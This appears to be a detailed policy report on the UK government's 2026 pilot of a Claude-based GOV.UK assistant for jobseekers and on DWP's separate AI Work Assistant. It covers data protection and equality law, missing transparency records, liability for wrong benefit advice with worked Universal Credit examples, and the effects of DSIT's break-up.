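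Anthropic didn't say whether "opting out" means that someone stops using the assistant, keeps using it with the memory turned off, or withdraws completely and has their past data erased. Claimants also have to be free to opt out in practice. Nobody has proposed making the assistant compulsory, but a single Universal Credit claimant aged 25 or over can lose up to £13.90 a day for breaking the conditions of the benefit, based on the rates in *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*. If a work coach recommends the assistant, some claimants will assume they had better use it.

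It is also unclear whether Anthropic's staff can read the assistant's conversations. They have no access to conversations in Chat, and the same could be true here. But Anthropic's engineers are helping to build the assistant, and engineers fixing an agent usually want to see the conversations that went wrong. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an article by the campaign group Privacy International, asks what suppliers of government AI can see, how long systems keep data and whether anyone uses it for further training. GDS has answered those questions for Chat and could do the same for the assistant in a page or two.

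### What data protection and equality law require

Before an organisation uses anyone's personal data, it needs a "lawful basis", which is a reason the UK GDPR accepts. The Government Digital Service relies on consent for Chat's users, but its terms also make them agree not to enter any personal data. That rule makes some sense for a tool that explains published guidance, but it would make the jobseeker assistant useless.

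Consent would fit the promise to let people opt out, since anyone who gives it can withdraw it. However, it must be freely given, which is harder to show when the government is asking and the person needs its help. GDS could instead rely on "public task", the basis that public bodies use for their official functions. Users could then object, but GDS could refuse in some circumstances. Chat's privacy notice uses this basis for personal data that appears on GOV.UK pages, but mistakenly cites Article 6(1)(f), which covers legitimate interests, instead of Article 6(1)(e).

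Special category data needs a further justification under Article 9. The most likely options for the assistant are explicit consent and "substantial public interest", which has extra conditions in UK law. GDS relied on the second to process sensitive data on GOV.UK pages, but its notice gave no such justification for health details that users type into Chat. That gap is minor for Chat, which tells people not to enter those details. The assistant would ask about health deliberately, so GDS would have to decide which justification applies first. Helen's explicit consent wouldn't cover her father's medical details, which is a reason not to save them.

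GDS would also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the law requires before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. An AI system that records the health and finances of unemployed people would almost certainly meet that test. A DPIA describes what the system does with personal data, whether each use is necessary, what could go wrong and how the organisation will prevent it. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the ICO before starting. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Agentic AI*, any expansion in what an agent does with personal data should get a fresh assessment, so a DPIA written for careers advice wouldn't be enough if the assistant also began helping people move home.

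Public bodies have a separate duty under the Equality Act 2010 to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity across characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. A reasonable test of the assistant would be to submit the same work history many times, changing only the age or sex, and compare the jobs it suggests. GDS can't leave this duty to its supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached it by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the force's facial recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse.

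### The missing transparency record

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies explain what an algorithm does, who supplies it, what data it uses and what could go wrong. Central government departments must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The requirement begins at the pilot stage, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

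The policy's examples include a language model that suggests services or resources a person may be eligible for after they explain their circumstances. This closely matches the GOV.UK assistant. GDS was already running the pilot in March 2026, so a record should exist by now, but no record, DPIA or privacy notice appears to be public.

| | GOV.UK Chat, October 2025 | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
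| Transparency record | Published 7 October 2025 | None apparently public |
| DPIA | Completed September 2025 | None apparently public |
| Lawful basis for users' data | Consent | Not stated |
| Storage of conversations | 12 months | Not stated |
| Anthropic's access to conversations | None | Not stated |

There may be an innocent explanation. If the Government Digital Service (GDS) tested the assistant only with a few recruited volunteers, it might consider that work too early to count as a "pilot" under the policy. The policy also sets no deadline for publishing, and the law doesn't generally require organisations to publish a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Even the GDS transparency record for Chat gives only the month in which GDS completed its DPIA.

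Commercial secrecy would be a weak excuse for publishing nothing. Under the policy, departments should withhold particular details if they must, and warn suppliers in the tender that the public will expect this openness. Someone could also request the assistant's record under freedom of information law. In September 2025 the ICO ordered DWP to disclose its list of AI tools awaiting publication on the transparency hub, apart from those already public. It rejected DWP's argument that it could withhold the list because it intended to publish the information later (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). The requester could cite that ruling, although the outcome would depend on what GDS had written and when it planned to publish.

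### Information, advice and decisions

The legal position depends partly on what the assistant does. If it explains that Universal Credit falls by 55p for each £1 of wages, it gives information, which is the same for everyone. If it tells a jobseeker that a shop job would leave her better off and that she should take it, it gives advice. The Department for Work and Pensions makes a decision when it sets the amount of her Universal Credit, and she can challenge that decision through a formal appeal.

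GDS treats Chat as a tool that only provides information. In its transparency record, GDS answers a question about appeals by stating that "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool". The jobseeker assistant falls between providing information and making decisions, because it would give advice but leave DWP to decide who gets which benefit.

Routing could make it harder to tell advice from decisions. If the assistant suggests a course to Helen, that is advice, and she can ignore it. But if a college had ten free places and took only people the assistant referred, not referring someone would in effect deny them a place.

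The law on fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects changed on 5 February 2026. Previously, organisations could make such decisions only under narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations must now tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

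Significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data are still prohibited unless certain conditions are met, such as explicit consent, according to the legal publisher Chambers. If the assistant had saved a note about a user's bad back, and that note affected who got one of the ten free places, this stricter rule would probably apply, even though nobody intended to make a medical decision. The ICO published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

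As long as the assistant only advises, these safeguards mostly don't apply. A jobseeker's clear right to challenge a computer's decision therefore has no equivalent for its advice, even when the advice does them more harm.

### How a wrong figure changes the answer

With Universal Credit, a lot can depend on one mistaken fact. The payment falls by 55p for each £1 a claimant earns (the taper), but some people can earn a certain amount, called the "work allowance", before it starts to fall. According to the GOV.UK page *Universal Credit*, only people who are responsible for a child, or who have a disability or health condition that affects their ability to work, get this allowance. It is £427 a month for those who get help with housing costs or live in temporary accommodation arranged by the council, and £710 for the rest. The Turn2us charity's guide *Universal Credit income* explains that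 the calculation uses earnings after tax, National Insurance and pension contributions.

Donna, an invented claimant, is 31 and lives alone with her four-year-old. Each month she gets a standard allowance of £424.90, £303.94 for her child and £600 towards her rent, a total of £1,328.84. A shop offers her a part-time job at £800 a month, which is too little for her to owe income tax or National Insurance. She isn't paying into a pension.

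She gets help with rent, so her work allowance is £427:

Earnings above the allowance: £800 − £427 = £373

Reduction in Universal Credit: £373 × 0.55 = £205.15

What she keeps from the job: £800 − £205.15 = **£594.85**

Her total income rises from £1,328.84 to £1,923.69. The job may also bring travel and childcare costs, and could affect other help, such as a council tax discount. Leaving those aside, this is how the answer changes if the assistant gets one thing wrong:

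| What the assistant assumes | Reduction | Donna keeps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | £205.15 | £594.85 | none |
| The £710 allowance | £49.50 | £750.50 | £155.65 too high |
| No work allowance | £440.00 | £360.00 | £234.85 too low |
| Last year's allowance of £411 | £213.95 | £586.05 | £8.80 too low |
| The 63p taper used until late 2021 | £234.99 | £565.01 | £29.84 too low |

In Donna's case, the costly mistakes come from missing information about her, while outdated figures do little harm. If she doesn't mention her rent and the assistant doesn't ask, it may tell her to expect nearly £1,900 a year more than she will get. If it overlooks her child, she might turn down a job that would have left her almost £600 a month better off.

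An assistant that wrongly applied the £710 allowance to Helen, who has no dependent children or health condition, would make a larger error. If she earned £700 a month, it would tell her that she could keep all of it, when she would lose £385 of Universal Credit and keep £315.

Ordinary software can do this arithmetic correctly, and GOV.UK already refers people to benefits calculators. The assistant should do the same, or pass its figures to a calculator instead of having Claude do the sums. But a calculator won't detect that someone has left out their rent. According to Parallel Parliament, Murray told MPs that the pilot's final reporting would consider accuracy. It would help if the reporting gave the size of the errors in pounds, because a single percentage would count an £8.80 mistake and a £234.85 one as equally wrong.

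Applying the wrong kind of rule can be worse than using the wrong number. In 2026/27, Carer's Allowance pays £86.45 a week to carers who earn no more than £204 a week after certain deductions, and nothing to anyone who earns more. An assistant that wrongly applied a taper might tell a carer earning £210 a week after those deductions that she would lose a few pounds. She would lose the whole payment, and if DWP kept paying her for 26 weeks, she would owe £2,247.70.

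### Two chatbots that gave wrong advice

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI and the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. The chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The city kept it online and strengthened the warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

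The comparison with GOV.UK Chat is fairly close, because both systems were supposed to answer from official pages. GDS has tested Chat much more thoroughly and publishes an accuracy figure, so there is no reason to expect mistakes on the same scale. The main lesson for the assistant is that a government may leave a public chatbot running long after learning that it gives bad answers.

In the other case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

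Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "remarkable", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

That second point is uncomfortable for GDS, whose main protection against Chat's mistakes is to link to the right pages and remind people to check them. But the decision came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind any British court. It also concerned a company that had sold the man a ticket, whereas GOV.UK is free, and Chat's users agree to terms that make them "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers.

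### Who would answer for a mistake in the UK

A jobseeker who lost money because of the assistant's advice would probably have to complain to the government, since they would have no contract with Anthropic. GDS runs the service, and its parent department would be legally responsible. In October 2025 that department was DSIT, which Chat's privacy notice names as the data controller, the body that decides how to use personal data. GDS has since moved to another department, so the responsibility should have moved with it.

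Suing would be difficult. English law allows people to claim for losses caused by careless statements, but they generally have to show that the speaker took responsibility for the advice and that it was reasonable to rely on it. A clear warning makes both harder to prove, and courts are often reluctant to impose this kind of liability on public bodies. But an assistant that asks about Helen's health, remembers her answers and recommends a particular job encourages more reliance than a search box does. No British court appears to have decided such a case about a government chatbot.

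A more realistic option is to complain to the department and then, through an MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration, including misleading advice. The ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't force the government to pay. In December 2024, ministers rejected a recommendation to compensate women for the way DWP had told them about changes to their state pension age. A new statutory process for complaints about personal data, such as a false note in the assistant's memory, has applied since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

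Benefit debts create a further problem, because DWP can recover overpaid Universal Credit even when its own mistake caused the overpayment. But in 2023 the High Court ruled that DWP had acted unlawfully by demanding repayment from a claimant, known as K, after assuring her that she was entitled to the money. It is doubtful whether K's argument would work for advice from the assistant, because the assurance would have come from a different department, through software that warns people it may be wrong.

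So GDS could give bad advice and DWP could collect the resulting debt, with neither clearly responsible for the loss. They could solve this before any launch by agreeing that DWP won't recover money from people who followed the assistant's advice in good faith. This would cost some money, but it would also give GDS a strong reason to find mistakes early.

Anthropic's share of the responsibility depends on its unpublished agreement with the government. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ICO doubts that governance can always be left to end users, so suppliers may have to put controls in place before release. It would be unusual for a company working unpaid to accept unlimited liability, so the government may be carrying most of the risk.

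GDS has also had advice that warnings aren't enough. Jeni Tennison chairs its Responsible AI Advisory Panel of outside experts. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026), she accepts that a disclaimer might "(arguably)" be sufficient for a private company. But she argues that when a public body gives inaccurate advice, it can harm the people who follow it and also reduces trust in public services. The panel is only advisory, so GDS doesn't have to act on this. Her argument applies especially to the assistant, because Donna can't check advice about taking a job against a page on GOV.UK.

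## What happened to the pilot during 2026

GDS was running a pilot of the assistant by March 2026. By early December the government had apparently not published an evaluation, participant numbers or a decision on whether to continue. In between, a new prime minister abolished DSIT, the department that had sponsored the project.

### When the pilot took place

On 27 January DSIT expected the pilot to begin "later this year", and Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* repeated the phrase. On 16 March the minister Ian Murray told an MP that GDS was already running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon", according to Parallel Parliament. Readers of the January announcement alone would probably have expected the pilot to start in the summer or autumn.

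Both statements could be true. February is later in the year than 27 January, so GDS could have started a short pilot soon after the announcement. Mthree's contract for the "GOV.UK Agents initiative" was due to end two weeks after Murray's answer, which is consistent with a short pilot if Mthree's work was part of it.

DSIT and Murray may also have used "pilot" for two different tests. The Pilot stage of Scan, Pilot, Scale covers everything from a first prototype to a full evaluation. Murray could have meant a small test with recruited volunteers, while DSIT meant a later trial with ordinary jobseekers. His wording fits an early test, because he called the assistant a "concept" and said the aim was to learn about the technology's potential value. If so, the government has given no sign that the larger trial has started.

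A third possibility is that GDS began testing before the announcement, perhaps soon after the contract's planned start in October 2025. The forecast in January would then have been out of date when DSIT published it, unless it referred to a further round of testing.

Officials could also conceivably have confused the assistant with GOV.UK Chat, since the Government Digital Service published the results of Chat's pilots on the day Murray answered. But the MP had asked specifically about the assistant developed with Anthropic, and Murray described a tool to help people through "complex life events", which doesn't sound like Chat. Two days later, according to Parallel Parliament, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Anthropic "are developing" the assistant. That statement is compatible with all of these explanations.

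The government could settle the matter by publishing the pilot's start date and a sentence about who took part.

### What the evaluation was to cover

The MP had asked about the pilot's effect on user satisfaction, the number of calls to government call centres and the accuracy of the information people received. Murray replied that the final reporting would consider "accuracy and value", but didn't mention satisfaction or calls.

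Leaving out calls was reasonable, because a small test can't noticeably change how many people ring a government helpline. Satisfaction is much easier to measure, and Murray may have counted it as part of "value", which he didn't define. He could have meant that people liked the assistant, that it saved them time, that it helped them find work or that it saved the government money. GDS could use a short questionnaire to find out whether people liked the assistant. To find out whether it helped them into work, GDS would need to follow them for months and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it, which would not have been possible in a pilot lasting a few weeks.

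Murray promised an evaluation but did not promise to publish it. The results should affect spending, since Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in February that the government was testing what AI could do "before committing significant public funds", according to Parallel Parliament.

### The missing results

GDS published results for Chat much sooner, releasing user numbers and an accuracy figure five months after Chat's app pilot began. If the assistant's pilot finished by the end of March, GDS has had eight months to publish the same figures for it.

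A test with a dozen volunteers might have produced little that GDS thought worth publishing. GDS may have wanted to run another round first, or its agreement with Anthropic may restrict what it can release. The results may also have been poor, but the lack of a report isn't evidence that the assistant failed.

The closest thing to a public finding comes from tests of AI Studio's career-planning prototype, which the team said gave "very positive" first signals. Rodger calls this work a "proof of concept" for applying AI to "a complex life moment", which is close to Murray's description of the pilot, so the prototype may have been part of it. If it was, those signals are the only result the public has seen. But Rodger doesn't mention Anthropic or a pilot, and doesn't give a date or the number of participants. She also writes that some of the harder design problems, such as adapting to the different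 difficulties people face, were still to come.

AI Studio's later posts are mostly about other situations. Kowalczyk describes working with the GOV.UK Chat team on an agent that could help someone start a business or become a parent. The work was in its "early stages", and the team planned to build an "agentic playground" to try out the agent's abilities. In another post, which was online by May 2026, Kowalczyk calls the software "our AI-enabled Chat agent".

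Agents could still reach the public as new functions in Chat, without GDS ever launching a separate assistant for jobseekers. That would match how DSIT first presented the idea, as a version of Chat. But GDS has not announced such a plan, and a different team may have continued the work on employment.

The assistant is also missing from a mid-year review of *A roadmap for digital government*, the digital strategy the government published in January 2026. For the review, *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*, Trendall (2026) checked the strategy's main commitments with government spokespeople. The AI part covers tools for planning, probation, tax and education. Among the projects the government was already extending, it lists tools "to find and understand content on GOV.UK", which sounds like Chat. The review couldn't cover everything, so the omission is only weak evidence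 about the assistant's progress, but it does suggest that the assistant wasn't prominent among the government's AI projects by the summer.

### What GDS leaders said about agents

Christine Bellamy of GDS discussed agents at a techUK conference in London in May, a few days before Chat's official launch on the 14th. She spoke about two months after Murray had said the pilot would conclude soon. Trendall published an account of the event on 29 June.

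Bellamy described three ways to improve GOV.UK. The first was to make it easier to reach, especially by phone. The second was chat, which she said might "take away some friction", but she didn't expect it to make "the big step change". The third was agents, which she thought needed the most work but probably had the most potential.

Bellamy added that "all the testing tells us that this is a bet worth exploring", which is the closest a senior official has come to reporting a result. Her remark is encouraging but far from an evaluation. She didn't identify the tests, and an idea can be worth exploring even when the first prototype gives many wrong answers.

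Bellamy also warned that GDS had to choose carefully what to invest in because "we haven't got the most money in the world". She said GDS was "starting to spend time now" thinking about suitable uses for agents. It wanted to use them on problems that were complex and important in everyday life, that GOV.UK and individual departments found hard to solve, and that people wouldn't hand over to a private company.

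GDS was starting to think about this in May, which is a little odd because DSIT had chosen employment more than a year earlier. Bellamy may have been talking about what should come next. But her last condition is awkward for a careers assistant, since many people already look for work through commercial websites and could ask a commercial chatbot for career advice. The government has a stronger case where a job affects someone's benefits, because it makes the rules and holds the records.

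At the same event, Kalbir Sohi, the government's first chief AI officer, said more bluntly that there was "a bit of a chasm between our ambition and where we are". He argued that the main difficulty was scale, because a tiny team can do very good work on a tiny problem and then have no way to expand it into a large service. In his experience, AI projects did better when their teams planned for scale from the beginning and developed AI in the same way as their other services.

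The assistant partly meets that test. GDS already runs the GOV.UK app and has taken Chat from an experiment to a public release, so it has many of the people and systems needed to run the assistant. But Anthropic's engineers were working on the pilot for free, and a national service would need a permanent team and a budget.

Sohi also said that much of the *AI Playbook*, the government's February 2025 guide for departments, was already out of date. He was reluctant to publish a new version because "it'll be wrong again". The pilot's results will also become outdated. Anthropic has released newer models since March, so an accuracy figure from the spring would soon be a poor guide to a current model's performance. Details of the mistakes would stay useful for longer, particularly if missing data or badly written guidance had caused them.

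### Lessons from the AI Exemplars

The AI Exemplars were a group of public-sector AI projects that the previous prime minister had chosen to show what the technology could do. On 11 June the Government Digital Service reviewed the programme's first ten months in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). The review doesn't discuss the assistant, but several of its lessons apply.

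GDS found that departments could run good pilots but that extending them was "slow and resource intensive". Teams kept meeting the same obstacles:

- They struggled to show early on that a project was valuable.
- Commercial and procurement rules held them back.
- Their data wasn't ready.

The assistant faces all three problems. Murray's answer shows that its value was still unknown in March. Moving from an unpaid pilot to a national service would probably require a new competition for a paid contract. Good advice also depends on current information about courses, jobs and benefits, which many organisations hold.

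GDS also found that departments were repeating each other's work. Such duplication is a clear risk for the assistant, because DWP has been developing its own AI tool for jobseekers.

In response, GDS planned to concentrate on fewer, larger projects run closely with departments, such as AI tutoring in schools and AI tools that help NHS staff read scans. If GDS selects the assistant as one of these projects, it could benefit from more money and attention. Otherwise, it is the kind of standalone pilot GDS wanted fewer of. Neither DSIT nor Anthropic had described a partnership with DWP, the department that would matter most.

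### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT. For a short time even GDS's future was unclear. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the changes raised questions about where it would go. The UK government answered them the next day in a fact sheet. The responsibilities that matter most for the assistant now lie with four departments:

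| Responsibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDS, which runs GOV.UK | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
| Benefits and Jobcentres | DWP | DWP |

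The government mainly argued that technology is no longer a separate part of the economy, so the departments responsible for industry, culture and public services should share responsibility for it. It moved AI adoption to the Cabinet Office because it considered the work urgent and wanted the centre of government to lead it. A new AI Taskforce there, with an adviser to the prime minister, would direct the overall strategy. According to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*, Baroness Smith, who announced the changes in the Lords, said advances in AI required a "whole-of-government approach from the centre".

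The government's reason for moving GDS to DCMS was the "inseparable nature of culture and technology". That is a decent argument for one department to oversee broadcasting and online safety, but it has little to do with helping people find work. The move does have practical advantages for the assistant. DCMS now handles digital identity, which an agent would need before it could act for someone, and it already handled youth policy, which suits a tool that DSIT first planned for younger people.

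Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT "a mistake" in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank. She wrote that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that the break-up would disrupt DSIT again when it had only just recovered from its own creation and from taking on GDS in 2024.

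More specifically, she criticised the government for separating AI from GDS. DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside the government's wider digital strategy, but the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and GDS is in neither of them. Dunlop also doubted that the Cabinet Office would get public bodies to adopt AI faster, because GDS, when it was based there, had struggled to change how departments used technology.

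Narayan kept the AI brief, became a minister of state and now attends cabinet. Bill Mitchell, a fellow of BCS, the professional body for computing, called an AI minister at cabinet level "an overdue recognition" of the technology's importance, but he also warned against disrupting the way the government oversees AI.

Dunlop's criticism is the more relevant one for the assistant. Narayan, who had cited the project in Parliament, has gained influence but no longer works in the department responsible for GDS. If GDS needs DWP to share data or connect its systems, DCMS will have to negotiate with DWP, possibly with help from the Cabinet Office.

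There is no public evidence that the break-up of DSIT delayed the assistant. No evaluation appeared in the four months between Murray's answer and the end of the department, so the reorganisation can't explain why none came out in the spring. It may help to explain why nothing has come out since July.

### Who is responsible for the assistant now

DCMS is now responsible for the assistant because it is responsible for GDS. The government doesn't appear to have said this about the assistant specifically, but an internal document that DSIT confirmed to Computer Weekly listed GDS and "its product teams" among the groups moving to DCMS. Within GDS, the assistant probably belongs to digital products, the area Bellamy was leading in May.

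It is less clear who would decide whether to extend it. The Cabinet Office took over public-sector AI adoption in July, but *Emily Middleton* (2024), the official profile of GDS's director general for digital transformation, still lists "the public sector adoption of AI" among her duties. The government updated the page in October 2026 and it correctly names her new department, so the wording is probably not just out of date. The overlap could be harmless if the Cabinet Office sets the policy and GDS helps departments carry it out. It would matter more if the assistant needed several million pounds and each department expected the other to pay.

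The fact sheet doesn't mention the agreements with Anthropic. DSIT signed the memorandum and ran the tender, but the memorandum is mostly about AI and the tender was for a GOV.UK product, so one could have passed to the Cabinet Office and the other to DCMS.

The Cabinet Office, the department in charge of AI adoption, has started a separate project on youth employment. On 20 November, four months after the break-up, it announced a 12-month partnership with DWP to build AI tools in the Liverpool City Region, beginning in January 2027. The engineers will come from the Incubator for AI, a government team that Dunlop had described in July as part of GDS. The project is meant for some of the people the GOV.UK assistant was first designed to help.

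### The plan for late 2027

Since the pilot, the UK government has apparently neither repeated nor withdrawn late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout. The steps before it stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Step | What DSIT planned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Within 6 to 12 months | GDS was piloting the assistant by March 2026 |
| Evaluation | At the end of the pilot | Apparently not published |
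| Decision to continue | Before each new stage | None announced |
| National rollout | Late 2027 at the earliest | No new date |

GDS was therefore on time with the pilot, and possibly early. What happened after the pilot is unclear. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's unpaid work continued, because the contract was due to end on 1 October 2026 unless the government extended it.

GOV.UK Chat also went through Scan, Pilot, Scale, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), so it gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps could take. GDS took 18 months to get from Chat's first large public pilot, in November 2024, to the official launch. The last part was much faster, taking less than six months from the start of the app pilot to the quiet release to all app users.

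If GDS began a public trial of the assistant in January 2027, it could release the assistant by July 2027 at the faster pace, which is comfortably within the plan. At the slower pace, it would release it in July 2028. GDS has learned a lot from Chat and can use better models, which favours the faster pace, but personal career advice is harder to test than answers about published guidance. Neither estimate includes time for a paid competition, and even the unpaid competition took more than five months from the tender to the announcement.

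## Other government AI tools and services for jobseekers

DWP released its own AI tool for jobseekers while GDS published nothing about its pilot. The AI Work Assistant, which also runs on Claude, went online in June 2026 for a three-month trial. It is part of a wider reform of Jobcentres that the government set out in 2024, before DSIT published its first notice about the GOV.UK assistant. If GDS's assistant reaches the public, jobseekers may already have a similar one from DWP.

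### Jobcentres and the Jobs and Careers Service

Benefit claimants get most of the government's help with finding work from work coaches at Jobcentres. According to UK Parliament, the DWP minister Andrew Western told an MP in September 2026 that DWP regularly updates coaches' training to cover the growing use of AI. He also pointed to a scheme for people changing careers that combines training, a work placement and a guaranteed interview.

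The government plans to merge Jobcentres with the National Careers Service in England to create a Jobs and Careers Service. UKAuthority reported initial funding of £55 million to develop and test new technology, including AI, for the service. A Jobcentre in Wakefield, West Yorkshire, began the first trial in June 2025, and DWP planned to launch the combined service in England in October 2026.

DWP's rule for the new service is "digital where possible, human when needed". In *Building a modern employment service*, Western explains that computers should do the routine work so that coaches have more time for conversations. It is hard to tell when someone needs a human, since a struggling jobseeker may not ask for one. If there are too few coaches, people will also get the digital service whether or not it suits them. FE Week's *PAC unclear how DWP will spend £55m* quotes the Public Accounts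 Committee, which examines government spending, complaining that DWP lacked funding for existing work coaches while it received £55 million to test new approaches.

The services available to a jobseeker also depend on where they live. DWP runs Jobcentres in England, Scotland and Wales, but the Scottish and Welsh governments control careers and skills support, which they provide through My World of Work and Careers Wales. In Northern Ireland, the devolved government runs employment support as well. DWP's job search site doesn't cover Northern Ireland, and DWP's *Help and advice* directs people there to a separate site, JobApplyNI.

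### DWP's AI Work Assistant

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the AI Work Assistant on 8 June 2026 at the start of London Tech Week. According to The Guardian's *Have you used the UK government’s new jobs AI tool?*, he said it would help people find suitable jobs and create CVs, and the government called it a "job centre in your pocket".

The AI Work Assistant is the conversational part of Work Hub, a DWP website for jobseekers and employers. Baroness Sherlock, answering for DWP in the Lords on 26 October, said Work Hub was open to all working-age adults, whether or not they claimed benefits. They can search for jobs, build a CV and create an action plan. *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*, from the CDI, the professional body for careers advisers, describes the assistant as a tool to help identify what someone needs.

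DWP designed the homepage, *Get work that works for you*, around people's state of mind. According to *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026), DWP's designers sorted jobseekers into four groups, from "resilient and ready" to "stuck and overwhelmed", by how confident they felt and how much they were doing to find work. The homepage has a statement for each group to identify with, such as "I've applied for so many jobs, I'm not getting anywhere", and leads them to suitable tools. Users found this easier than a page that simply presented the tools, but that doesn't show whether it helped anyone get a job.

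Under DWP's *Work Hub terms of use*, the service offers only "tailored information" about jobs, careers and training for people aged 16 and over, and gives no advice about benefits. DWP warns that AI answers may be false, incomplete, misleading or out of date, and that nobody checks them before the user sees them. It also says the answers are not official government advice and that it isn't responsible for them. Users can report a bad answer through a contact link at the bottom of every page.

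These warnings are blunt, but the government's advertising is less careful. On its campaign page *Thinking about taking your next step?*, it tells people who need "personalised advice" to talk to "our friendly AI work assistant" at any hour. Someone who follows that invitation expects advice, and can learn only from the terms of use that the tool gives information they shouldn't rely on. Jeni Tennison's argument that disclaimers may not be enough for a public body applies to this tool, which people could already use.

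#### What DWP does with the conversations

DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy* states that the AI Work Assistant uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, in accounts that DWP controls. DWP does not specify which models. Amazon processes the data under DWP's instructions and may not use it for anything else.

DWP keeps "anonymised" records of chats for up to 24 months, twice as long as GDS said it would keep conversations in the test version of GOV.UK Chat. Deleting an account removes the user's CVs and personal information immediately, but the chat history remains for another 24 months. DWP keeps these records partly to help people who report problems with their accounts. That would be difficult if nobody could trace a record to a person, so the records may not be fully anonymous.

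DWP also says it does not use the records for benefit claims. This promise matters because claimants can lose money if they don't do enough to find work, and one of the statements users can choose on the homepage is "I look at plenty of jobs but I rarely apply." A Universal Credit claimant would have good reason not to choose it if a work coach might see the answer.

Western wrote in March that the new Jobs and Careers Service would let DWP see what Universal Credit claimants had done and whether they were meeting their commitments. This could help claimants prove that they have applied for jobs. It could also make people much less honest with the AI Work Assistant, which can't help with problems they hide. Before connecting Work Hub to Universal Credit, DWP should make clear which records a work coach could see.

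### Separate from the Anthropic project

Like the tool DSIT announced in January, the AI Work Assistant is a government AI assistant for jobseekers, powered by Claude and on trial in 2026. Press coverage made the two easy to confuse. HRreview's *‘Job centre in your pocket’ plan raises questions over role of AI*, for example, attributed the AI Work Assistant to "the government" without naming a department.

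The AI Work Assistant and the GOV.UK assistant appear to be separate projects. DWP owns the AI Work Assistant and decides how to use its data, while GDS was responsible for the pilot of the GOV.UK assistant. In January Anthropic described its project as a collaboration with DSIT. In the Work Hub terms, DWP names Amazon and DeskPro, which handles messages from users, as partners that may have built or supported some of the tools, but it doesn't list Anthropic. DWP seems to use Claude as an ordinary cloud customer would, without Anthropic's engineers working alongside its staff.

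The departments have some links. People can sign in to Work Hub with GOV.UK One Login, which GDS runs, and DWP's designers worked with GDS on branding and illustrations. GDS may also have passed on lessons from its pilot, but neither department has said so.

The June launch therefore doesn't show that GDS's pilot succeeded, and may even call its purpose into question. In December 2025 the minister Diana Johnson said only that any AI in the new jobs service would go through assessment and procurement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2025). Six months later DWP had a public careers tool running on Claude, with no announced partnership with Anthropic. GDS's project would need to offer more than careers advice from the same family of models.

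### After the three-month trial

The trial should have ended in early September. DWP has apparently not published any results or said whether it extended the trial. In October Sherlock described Work Hub as a working service but didn't mention the AI Work Assistant, so it is unclear whether jobseekers can still use it.

Sherlock was also asked what Work Hub was supposed to achieve and how DWP would judge its success. She replied that DWP was collecting "a range of metrics which will help inform the success measures", according to UK Parliament. So more than four months after the launch, DWP still had no public definition of success. A department that chooses its measures after seeing the figures can easily choose flattering ones, though it can be reasonable to leave some targets open while a service is changing.

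DWP calls its method "test and learn", which means trying something on a small scale and improving it before extending it. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found that the department had much of what this requires, but needed to apply good practice more consistently and get better at sharing what it learned.

DWP also had no separate cost figure for Work Hub because it spread staff and money across several digital services, Sherlock said, according to UK Parliament. She called such services "cost-effective", but nobody outside DWP can check that claim without a cost or a result.

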